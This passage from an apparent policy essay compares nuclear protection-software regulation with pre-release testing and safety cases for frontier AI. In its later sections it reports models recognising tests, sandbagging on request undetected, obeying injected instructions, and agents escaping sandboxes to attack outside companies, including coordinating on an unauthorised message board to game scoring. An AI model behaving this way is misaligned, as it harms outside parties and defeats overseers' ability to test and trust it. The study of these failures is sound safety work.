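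Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice, and found that even combinations of different methods could fall short by several orders of magnitude. They were directly criticizing aviation rules, which demanded a tiny failure rate but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted evidence about how the developers had worked. They thought society should either do without such software, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

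*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) argues that the message of the earlier work still holds, although faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. The paper also says that the limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Many people who cited the earlier work had assumed that it set a fixed limit, which the paper denies.

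AI developers are in a similar position. A company could collect a billion hours of operation in six weeks by running a million copies of a model, so machine time is not the main obstacle. It would also need inputs that resemble what users and attackers will send, and a reliable way to recognize bad answers.

### When every copy fails at once

A protection system may have four channels that vote on whether to shut down the reactor, so that one bad relay neither blocks a shutdown nor causes a false one. A common cause can still make all four fail. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the cause in analogue systems was usually a slow process such as corrosion, so workers had a fair chance of noticing the first bad channel before the others failed. But four channels that run identical software can all fail at the same instant.

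In July 1993, the commissioners adopted a policy on shared faults in digital systems, which the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* reproduces. For each accident in its safety analysis, the applicant must assume that a shared fault also occurs in the digital system. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a "diverse means" of performing that function or a suitable substitute, and the applicant must explain why the same fault is unlikely to affect the diverse means. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers.

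The applicant assumes that the software has failed and shows that the plant would withstand the failure, much as deterministic analysis assumes that a pipe has broken. So nobody has to estimate how likely the software is to fail.

The commissioners were more lenient than their staff had wanted. They classed these failures as beyond the design basis, which let applicants use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. The staff was already willing to accept ordinary equipment of good quality as the diverse backup, and the commissioners decided that the manual controls and displays did not need the formal safety grade either. The staff had also wanted those controls to be hardwired, but the commissioners decided to judge that case by case.

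The NRC also expects engineers to follow a disciplined development process, checking each stage of the work against written requirements, but it does not treat a good process as proof. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its reviewers, testing alone can rule out a shared software fault only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. The tested system must also accurately represent the one the plant will install.

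Only very simple devices can meet that standard. A device with 40 on-off inputs has about a trillion possible input combinations, which a computer running a million tests a second could check in under two weeks. The same computer would need about 38 billion years to test every sequence of two combinations. The NRC accepts that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can fully test digital control systems or know all the ways they might fail.

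In 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a more flexible policy. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the agency's most senior staff official, asked the commissioners to let applicants use PRA to argue that a particular software failure would add too little risk to justify an automatic backup. This seems to require the probability of the failure, which nobody can estimate, and Dorman wrote that there was still too little experience to quantify it with confidence. He proposed that applicants use a deliberately pessimistic value.

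Suppose, using invented figures, that a digital system has to act in an event expected once in 10,000 years, and that the plant's other equipment would fail to prevent core damage one time in 200. Even if the software failed every time, it would add core damage only once in two million years. The NRC generally regards an increase of less than one in a million in the yearly chance of core damage as very small, so the applicant could argue that the system needs no further backup. This argument depends on the rest of the plant and would hold however unreliable the software was. For the most important systems, NRC staff would not approve a calculation that relied on careful design to make a shared fault less likely.

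The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, “Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures”* (2022) supported the proposal but stressed the importance of manual backups that don't depend on software. The commissioners approved it in May 2023 and went further than the staff had. Dorman had written that relaxing the requirement for independent manual controls on the basis of risk was impractical. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant is equally safe. The applicant must still provide a diverse backup when a shared failure would matter to the plant's risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate.

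### Sizewell B

British regulators faced the problem at Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Westinghouse supplied a computerized primary protection system, with four channels and two-out-of-four voting, to handle every design-basis fault. Its software had roughly 100,000 lines. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had warned the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in an open letter that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. A secondary protection system of directly wired switches, which used no software, backed up the computers.

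The inspectorate would not let the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, operate the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case. According to an October 1991 parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, *Sizewell B*), the inspectorate wanted "excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards. British policy still has two such "legs", one covering how well the developers built the system and the other covering independent checks on the result.

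Much of the independent work at Sizewell B was static analysis, which examines code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes an analysis made after the software was written. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare what the code would do with what its specification required. Nuclear Electric's engineers also checked that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code, because a faulty compiler could have added an error that would not be visible in the source.

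This work depends on a specification of what the program should do and on code that people can read. Britain still uses this approach on much larger projects. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will use MALPAS on the protection software for two new reactors in Somerset, in the biggest formal proof yet attempted with the tool.

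The regulators also limited the reliability that could be claimed for the software. European nuclear regulators, including Britain's, agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the system has to act. A claim at that limit is just about testable, because about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence. But according to Littlewood and Strigini, Sizewell B needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million demands. If the software is assumed to fail once in 10,000 demands, a second system must fail no more than once in 1,000, and its failures must be independent of the software's.

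Independence is more plausible here than it was for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, because wired switches and computers have little in common. But both could still fail because of a shared bad sensor or a designer's misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from the inspectorate, has continued to raise this concern. When it assessed the British version of the EPR, the design for Hinkley Point C, ONR wanted the reliability figures for the protection systems justified both separately and in combination.

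Sizewell B's three decades without a serious accident are weak evidence that its software is reliable. If the protection system had faced one real demand a year and never failed, the rule of three would support only the claim that it fails on fewer than about one in ten demands. Confidence in a lower failure rate has to come from the testing, the code analysis and the switches.

### An AI component in a nuclear plant

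ONR has begun to examine how far this approach could apply to AI. It commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a British safety consultancy that also worked on an earlier ONR study of AI. The paper covers AI in nuclear operations, such as software that predicts when a pump will need maintenance or robots that clean up old sites. It mostly assumes that training stops before deployment, because Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that a continuously learning system is safe.

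Engineers can normally trace a requirement through the design and into particular lines of code, but they can't do this with a trained model. The developer starts with a loose requirement, such as finding people in an image, then gathers examples, which become the real specification. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program and would not need AI. Without a complete specification, they can't list all the ways the model might fail. Retraining the model to correct one error is also risky, because it can change the model's behaviour on every other input.

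Edge cases are a further difficulty for testing. If a pump works at 50 and 60 degrees, an engineer can be fairly sure that it works at 55. A model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so good results for both are weak evidence about the inputs between them. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to provide the necessary confidence.

Both parts of the British approach are weaker for AI as a result. Good practice in AI development changes too quickly for regulators to set a stable standard for it. Static analysis can show that the program running a model won't crash, but it reveals almost nothing about what the model will do.

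Adelard proposes assessing the whole system around the model, including monitors that limit what the AI component can do. An automatic monitor might, for example, reject any command that would push a valve beyond a fixed range. This check doesn't require an explanation of why the model produced the command. Setting the limits is a compromise, because limits that are too tight make the AI useless. Adelard also warns that a monitor or an operator may stop a highly autonomous AI system unnecessarily because the first steps of a good plan look like a malfunction.

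Human supervisors are a less reliable safeguard than they appear. A safety driver in an autonomous car has to notice the danger and take over in time to stop. Organizations sometimes put a person in that position mainly to have someone to blame. Adelard calls this a "liability sink".

### Whether a frontier model can have a simpler backup

Regulators accepted software in reactor protection without knowing its true failure rate, because it did a narrow job and a simpler system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini note that a nuclear protection system could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. Even Sizewell B's much longer program performed a task that engineers could specify and check.

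A frontier model can't be small in this sense. People want it because it does tasks nobody specified in advance, and its behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers fixed by training. A company could train a small model for one job instead of a frontier model, and many customers might be better off with it.

A simpler backup looks more promising, since anyone can switch off a server, but it is hard to know when to do so. A few measurements show that a reactor is in trouble, and inserting the control rods and cooling the core is nearly always the right response. No comparable measurement shows that a model is helping a criminal, because a legitimate security tester may ask for almost the same code. A monitor that could tell the criminal from the tester would probably have to be another large model, trained on much of the same material. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason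 to expect that the two models would make some of the same mistakes. Switching off the server is also too late if the user already has the code or a thief has copied the model.

Simple limits can work where a model can act in only a few ways. A bank can cap the payments that a model makes, and a laboratory can keep a model off the internet. The NRC's pessimistic assumption is useful in these cases too. A regulator could assume that the model does the worst thing its connections allow and ask whether the surrounding safeguards would contain the damage. They probably would if the model only sorts maintenance records for an engineer to check. But if the model has strong hacking skills and open access to the internet, the worst case may be the catastrophe that the licence is supposed to prevent, and the developer would again have to argue that the model is unlikely to cause it.

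## What testing before release can show about a general-purpose model

Without a simple backup, the developer of a frontier model has to show that the model itself is unlikely to do serious harm. The obvious way is to test it and count the failures, as drug companies do. AI developers already test in stages, a little like clinical trials, though they usually decide for themselves when to move to the next one.

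### Phases for a model

The developer first tests the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that has no connection to the outside world if it works properly. These tests measure what the model can do and whether it misbehaves when it gets the chance. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out from such tests that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports that OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

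Outsiders also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI does similar work in the United States. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, whereas a phase 3 drug trial usually takes at least a year.

The next stage is limited access. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Limited access shows how a model behaves in real work, among people who will probably report problems. But vetting is meant to keep out attackers, so this stage shows little about what they could do with the model.

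In a staged release, the developer gives more people access while keeping some restrictions. The nearest example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, and releasing it tests whether they withstand use by the public. A drug company would have studied the partners' results before a public release, but Anthropic launched the two versions together.

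Developers can see the full range of what people do with a model only after general release. OpenAI runs an automated monitor on all outside use of Astra in which the model uses tools. Millions of people may already have access by the time a model is in general release, so this monitoring is closer to the FDA's collection of side-effect reports than to a clinical trial.

### A million conversations

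Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about

3 / 1,000,000 = 0.000003,

or three per million. If the public then has a billion conversations a day with the model, there could be up to 3,000 serious failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure.

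OpenAI ran a smaller test of this kind on Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one using simulated tools. An automated monitor then graded the results for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against what the user or developer intended. The monitor found no actions at severity 4, the highest grade, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of such actions below about 1 in 18,000 tasks, which would still allow up to about 55 a day if the model handled a million tasks daily.

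The test was more useful for comparing models. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above on 34 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same set of tasks. Severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without asking and disabling monitoring systems. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the tasks are reasonably independent. As in a controlled trial, both models faced the same conditions, so many flaws in the simulation would affect them equally. But a proof-of-safety rule requires evidence that Astra is safe enough, and a comparison with Sol can provide it only if the regulator already knows that Sol was safe enough.

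All these limits assume that the test conversations are a fair sample of later ones. OpenAI checked how realistic its simulation was by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, while a perfect imitation would have been chosen 50 percent of the time. That is a good result for coding inside OpenAI, but the company says it is less informative about outside use, because the public asks for different things.

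Developers can also replay the public's conversations with models, but this doesn't cover situations that haven't happened yet. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. Testers have to invent those situations, and a model may notice that they are invented.

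### A model that recognises the test

A language model may behave differently in a test than outside it. Drug trials blind the patients and doctors, but they need no similar precaution for the drug, because a molecule does the same thing inside a trial as outside it.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent used tools. The best model still did worse than people, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

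In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They first searched for the combination of up to five questions that best brought out each model's ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

These scores are somewhat less alarming than they look. Many of the test transcripts were short exam questions, which are easy to recognize. The models also tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more genuine than real conversations with other companies' models, so they were partly reacting to a style of writing. Finally, Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a transcript was a test, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never think about it otherwise.

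Other researchers therefore count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Apollo found that Astra did so in its written reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at its longest reasoning setting. Because these mentions were so common and Apollo had so little time for testing, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned. The FDA would probably not approve a drug if the investigators reported the same about their own trial.

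A model may recognize a test without saying so, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. A simple classifier distinguished test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity, with a score above 0.7 for all six. This shows that the models represent some difference between tests and real use, but not that they act on it.

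Models sometimes appear to behave better when they recognize a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in OpenAI's models but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing the test. However, when OpenAI excluded replayed tasks in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion can't account for suspicions that a model never wrote down.

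Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that its actions have no real effects. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The whole environment, including the internet, was simulated. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. AISI was still running experiments to test whether this was the case.

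Testers can try to keep a model from recognizing a test by making the test more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a simulation of Anthropic's coding tool and ran ordinary programming tasks through it. When they asked models to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But models still sometimes suspected a test in the scenarios that mattered most, where they could sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it could reason first, and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

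### Copies and attackers

The rule of three treats each conversation as a separate piece of evidence. A trial with 3,000 patients tests a drug in 3,000 different bodies, but a million test conversations all involve the same model, and testers often repeat scenarios to get enough runs. In an incident Anthropic described in September 2026, four runs of the same evaluation all led to attacks on the same outside company.

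Suppose the million conversations are 1,000 scenarios that the developer ran 1,000 times each. If the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the developer would have learned about only 1,000 situations, and the upper limit under the rule of three would be failures in 3 of every 1,000 new ones. At a billion conversations a day, the limit would rise from 3,000 failures a day to three million. Models do vary between runs, so the true limit is somewhere between these two figures, but few developers publish enough about their tests for an outsider to estimate it.

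Identical copies of a model also tend to fail at the same time. If a drug injures one patient in 100,000, the injuries usually occur in different towns over several years, and doctors may notice the first few in time to prevent others. If a popular web page contains something that makes a model fail, thousands of copies can fail within the same hour. The average number of failures per day may be no higher, but people have less time to react, and the copies may add to one another's damage.

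Attackers make matters worse because they search for failures. A model might always give dangerous help when someone uses a certain odd phrase, which ordinary users stumble on once in ten million conversations. A test of a million random conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. At a billion conversations a day, the phrase would cause about 100 failures a day. If somebody then posted it online and 100,000 people tried it the next day, the failure rate would rise about a thousandfold, even though the model would be the same one that passed the test.

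Developers therefore hire people, and increasingly use other models, to attack their products before release, a practice called red-teaming. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether Astra would obey malicious instructions hidden in material it was asked to work with. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 percent, and an attacker who tried 500 times would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks may resist any number of them, but a failure rate still means little here without the number of attempts an attacker can make.

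Red-teaming can at least show how much skilled effort it took to break a model. A regulator might find that more useful than a failure rate, as long as it remembered that the public includes far more attackers than any company can hire, and that those attackers have more time.

### Harms without a list

Drug trials also depend on knowing which outcomes to count. Carpenter and Ezell contrast liver damage, which doctors can define and measure, with AI harms that may be impossible to list in advance, let alone assign probabilities to.

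A regulator can learn more from a warning sign in a drug trial than from one in a model test. Two cases of drug-induced jaundice in a trial support a rough estimate of later liver failures, because doctors know how often such jaundice leads to liver failure. Astra's 34 severity-3 flags don't support a similar estimate, because nobody knows how many deleted files or disabled monitors go with one catastrophe, or whether they are related to catastrophes at all.

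Red-teaming doesn't remove the problem, because testers look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator list requirements for each model and that the developer plan an experiment for each requirement. It identifies writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments as two of the main difficulties with this scheme.

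The list of tests does grow after failures. Following the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added an exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, and OpenAI began to build tests for agents that contact one another without permission. Drug regulators' lists grew in much the same way, but the human body, unlike AI models, did not change in the meantime.

Carpenter and Ezell think a sensible regulator would consider how people would respond to a danger, as well as what could go wrong. They don't conclude that it should ban every model it can imagine going wrong, since someone can invent a story in which almost any model ends the world.

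### What testers can measure well

A regulator may not need a complete list of harms if it can measure the abilities that the worst harms require. This is probably the best reply to Carpenter and Ezell, and it works fairly well for cyberattacks. Testers can set up a copy of real software and see whether the model breaks into it. A single clear success shows that the model has the ability, so testers don't need a large sample or a theory of how the model works. OpenAI's tests of Astra revealed a dangerous ability while there was still time to tighten security and add safeguards, as pre-release tests should.

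Testers learn much less from a model's failure at a task than from its success. The model might succeed with better tools or more time, or it might be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no sign that it does so unprompted, but the finding means a poor score no longer guarantees low ability. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a proof-of-safety rule needs evidence that it is safe.

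Biological risk is harder to test because a model can't make a pathogen by itself, and somebody has to do the laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical problems in virus research, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. But in the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of virus-related tasks, one group with AI models and the other with only the ordinary internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

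The trial suggests that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into dangerous skill, but it was too small to show that AI gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent with 90 percent power would take nearly 600 people per group. Researchers also can't ethically test the outcome they fear, so they have to use safer stand-ins. By late 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old.

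Still, this was a randomized controlled trial of a dangerous capability, with an outcome chosen beforehand. A regulator could require more such trials. They measure how much a model helps a particular kind of person with a particular task, a narrow question like those that drug trials answer. They would not show how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

### When the test harms outsiders

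Drug trials injure people, but the volunteers know about the risk and agree to take it. In July 2026, an AI evaluation harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. Models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the evaluator METR during six days at OpenAI's offices. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on a task, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to cheat on the problems, and they seem to have attacked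 mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that the cheating would pass. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organizations, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, the testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's *Improving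 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

In its September assessment, Anthropic treated the models' behaviour as more than an innocent misunderstanding. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not, and stopped only when researchers replayed the episode with unmistakable proof that the internet was real. Anthropic described this as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also noted that the models stuck to their assigned tasks, did not hide what they did, and were running without the safeguards of the public versions.

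Anthropic had examined Mythos 5 before releasing it in June and rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low. The company acknowledges that its audits gave no warning of anything this serious. In a later system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". When Anthropic recreated the incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on the real internet.

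Testers therefore have to choose between limiting the damage a model can do and making the test convincing. A model with no connection to the outside world can do little damage there, but it has more clues that it is in a test. Real connections reduce those clues but put people outside the test at risk. Drug researchers don't face quite the same problem, because sealing a hospital ward doesn't change what a drug does to the liver.

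After the TGN1412 disaster, drug trials adopted the precaution of dosing one volunteer and waiting before treating the next. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to prove that its sandbox can contain the model, run a single copy under close watch, and get permission before starting hundreds more. Nobody would need to understand why models misbehave, but the regulator would need authority over tests of models that may never go on sale.

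## Safety cases and mathematical guarantees as evidence for AI

Test results show that a model is safe only if somebody explains why they are enough. British nuclear operators give this explanation in a safety case, and since 2024 several groups of researchers have urged AI developers to do the same. Others want developers to go further and prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits.

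### The operator argues and the regulator objects

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Every nuclear site licence requires the operator to have an adequate safety case for anything it does that may affect safety. ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of a plant's life. The operator writes and owns the case, and ONR's inspectors check it for weaknesses. ONR expects an adequate case before a project moves from design to construction or from construction to operation, and a thorough review about every ten years after that.

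The NRC tells American applicants how hot the fuel's cladding may get, while ONR mostly sets goals and lets the operator choose how to show that it has met them. For example, an operator might claim that the fuel will keep its radioactive material sealed in during normal running and foreseeable faults. The argument explains why the operator believes this, and the evidence might include calculations, experiments and operating records. The operator also has to point out the weaknesses in its design and its case.

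British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a test that goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, an operator can refuse a further precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a new pump would cost £2 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. The operator might still have to buy it, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, because a factor of two may not be gross. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it? ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the precaution.

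Those two questions would work quite well for AI, because a regulator can ask them without a theory of how models fail. It could ask why a developer had not removed certain virology papers from the training data, or why it had not checked the identity of users who wanted help with dangerous viruses. But a developer could take every practicable precaution and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. And without an estimate of the risk, nobody can say whether the cost of reducing it is grossly disproportionate. Nuclear inspectors often avoid that calculation by comparing a plant with established good practice. ONR acknowledges that this comparison helps less in novel situations, and almost every situation in frontier AI is novel.

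### A case about biological weapons

A developer that wants to claim its model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon first has to define that claim. A usable definition might be that, for the next year, the model will not noticeably raise the chance that a person without specialist training succeeds, compared with using only the ordinary internet.

The developer then needs an argument, and companies often build one by dividing the threat into stages. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists ideation, design, building and testing. A plot fails if any indispensable stage fails, so the developer doesn't have to show that its model is useless at every stage. It could concede that the model explains biology well and argue that an amateur would still fail at the laboratory work.

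| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs rarely manage the laboratory work alone | Past attempts, and trials with harmless substitutes | The plotter hires somebody with the skills |
| The model adds little to what the internet offers | A randomized trial with and without the model | The trial is too small, or the model underperforms on purpose |
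| This will stay true for a year | Forecasts, and tests with better tools | New tools arrive sooner than expected |

Active Site's randomized trial could serve as evidence for the middle row, but it was too small to be conclusive. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the evidence on biological risk as limited and contested, and warns that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of real weapons development. The evaluations could therefore overstate the risk, because a real plot has more ways to go wrong, or understate it, because a real plotter may have years to practise.

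Setting out the case shows a reviewer which parts of the argument to challenge, though it doesn't make any of this evidence stronger. If a developer published only the trial result, readers would have to work out for themselves that the developer's conclusion also depended on plotters being unable to hire a biologist.

### The first cases for frontier AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (March 2024). They wrote that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to misuse its abilities. If AI systems became too advanced for people to judge, the developer might have to rely on advice from other AI systems that had earned trust.

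The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks, because it concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold. It now has to argue that safeguards and the model's own behaviour make it safe, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a case that would state the safety objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Reviewers would presume the system unsafe until the developer convinced them otherwise. In the paper's example, a model open to anyone with a free account must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support this, experts choose "red lines",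 levels of ability that would make such an event possible, and the developer tests whether the model falls short of them. Outside red-teamers look for mistakes, and forecasters estimate how much the model might improve with better tools after release.

None of that evidence establishes a probability anywhere near as low as one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. The objective could omit the number, but the regulator would then have to decide in each case how persuasive the argument must be. Buhl and colleagues also note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

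Feakins and his co-authors, who work on safety at the University of York, think both papers use the name "safety case" but omit much of the method. They mainly object that AI researchers write the case after building the model, to justify releasing it. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. Feakins and his colleagues also criticize the logic of some published examples. One about cyberattacks puts test results directly under the claim that the model posed no risk of a novel attack, with no argument to connect them.

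In their own outline for biological and similar weapons, the developer first filters dangerous material out of the training data, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits some access to identified users and monitors how people use the model. The outline gives the effect of most of these steps as a placeholder, "X%". This is useful because it shows a developer what to measure, but most of the work is in finding the actual figures.

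The criticism is fair, though its remedy will probably achieve less for AI than for engines. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate how much stronger it will be, but a developer who filters training data, sensible as that is, has to test the finished model to find out what the filtering achieved.

### What developers publish

In 2026 AI developers mostly publish system cards, which report the tests and safeguards for one model, and safety frameworks, which set out company-wide policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks. But in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that developers do not supply safety cases that customers could build into their own.

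Barrett and colleagues used an imaginary company, RobotCorp, to show why customers might want a safety case. RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. To argue that the robots are safe, it needs a reason to believe the agent won't sabotage the code. The closest thing available to such a reason was a 2025 research paper in which Google DeepMind staff outlined an argument that a model can't scheme effectively if it fails tests of stealth and of knowledge about its own situation.

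Anthropic has come closer with its risk reports. In October 2025 it published one arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, and METR published an outside review. Anthropic later changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", but nobody outside the company can say how big that change is, because the terms have no agreed meaning.

Other companies sometimes offer a single figure as evidence of safety. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) records Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of requests related to biological weapons. The remaining 2 percent could be harmless textbook questions or the most dangerous requests in the test. A proper safety case would require Meta to identify the requests the model did not refuse and explain why that was acceptable.

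### The Nimrod's safety case

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, when escaped fuel touched a pipe hot enough to ignite it. All 14 people on board died.

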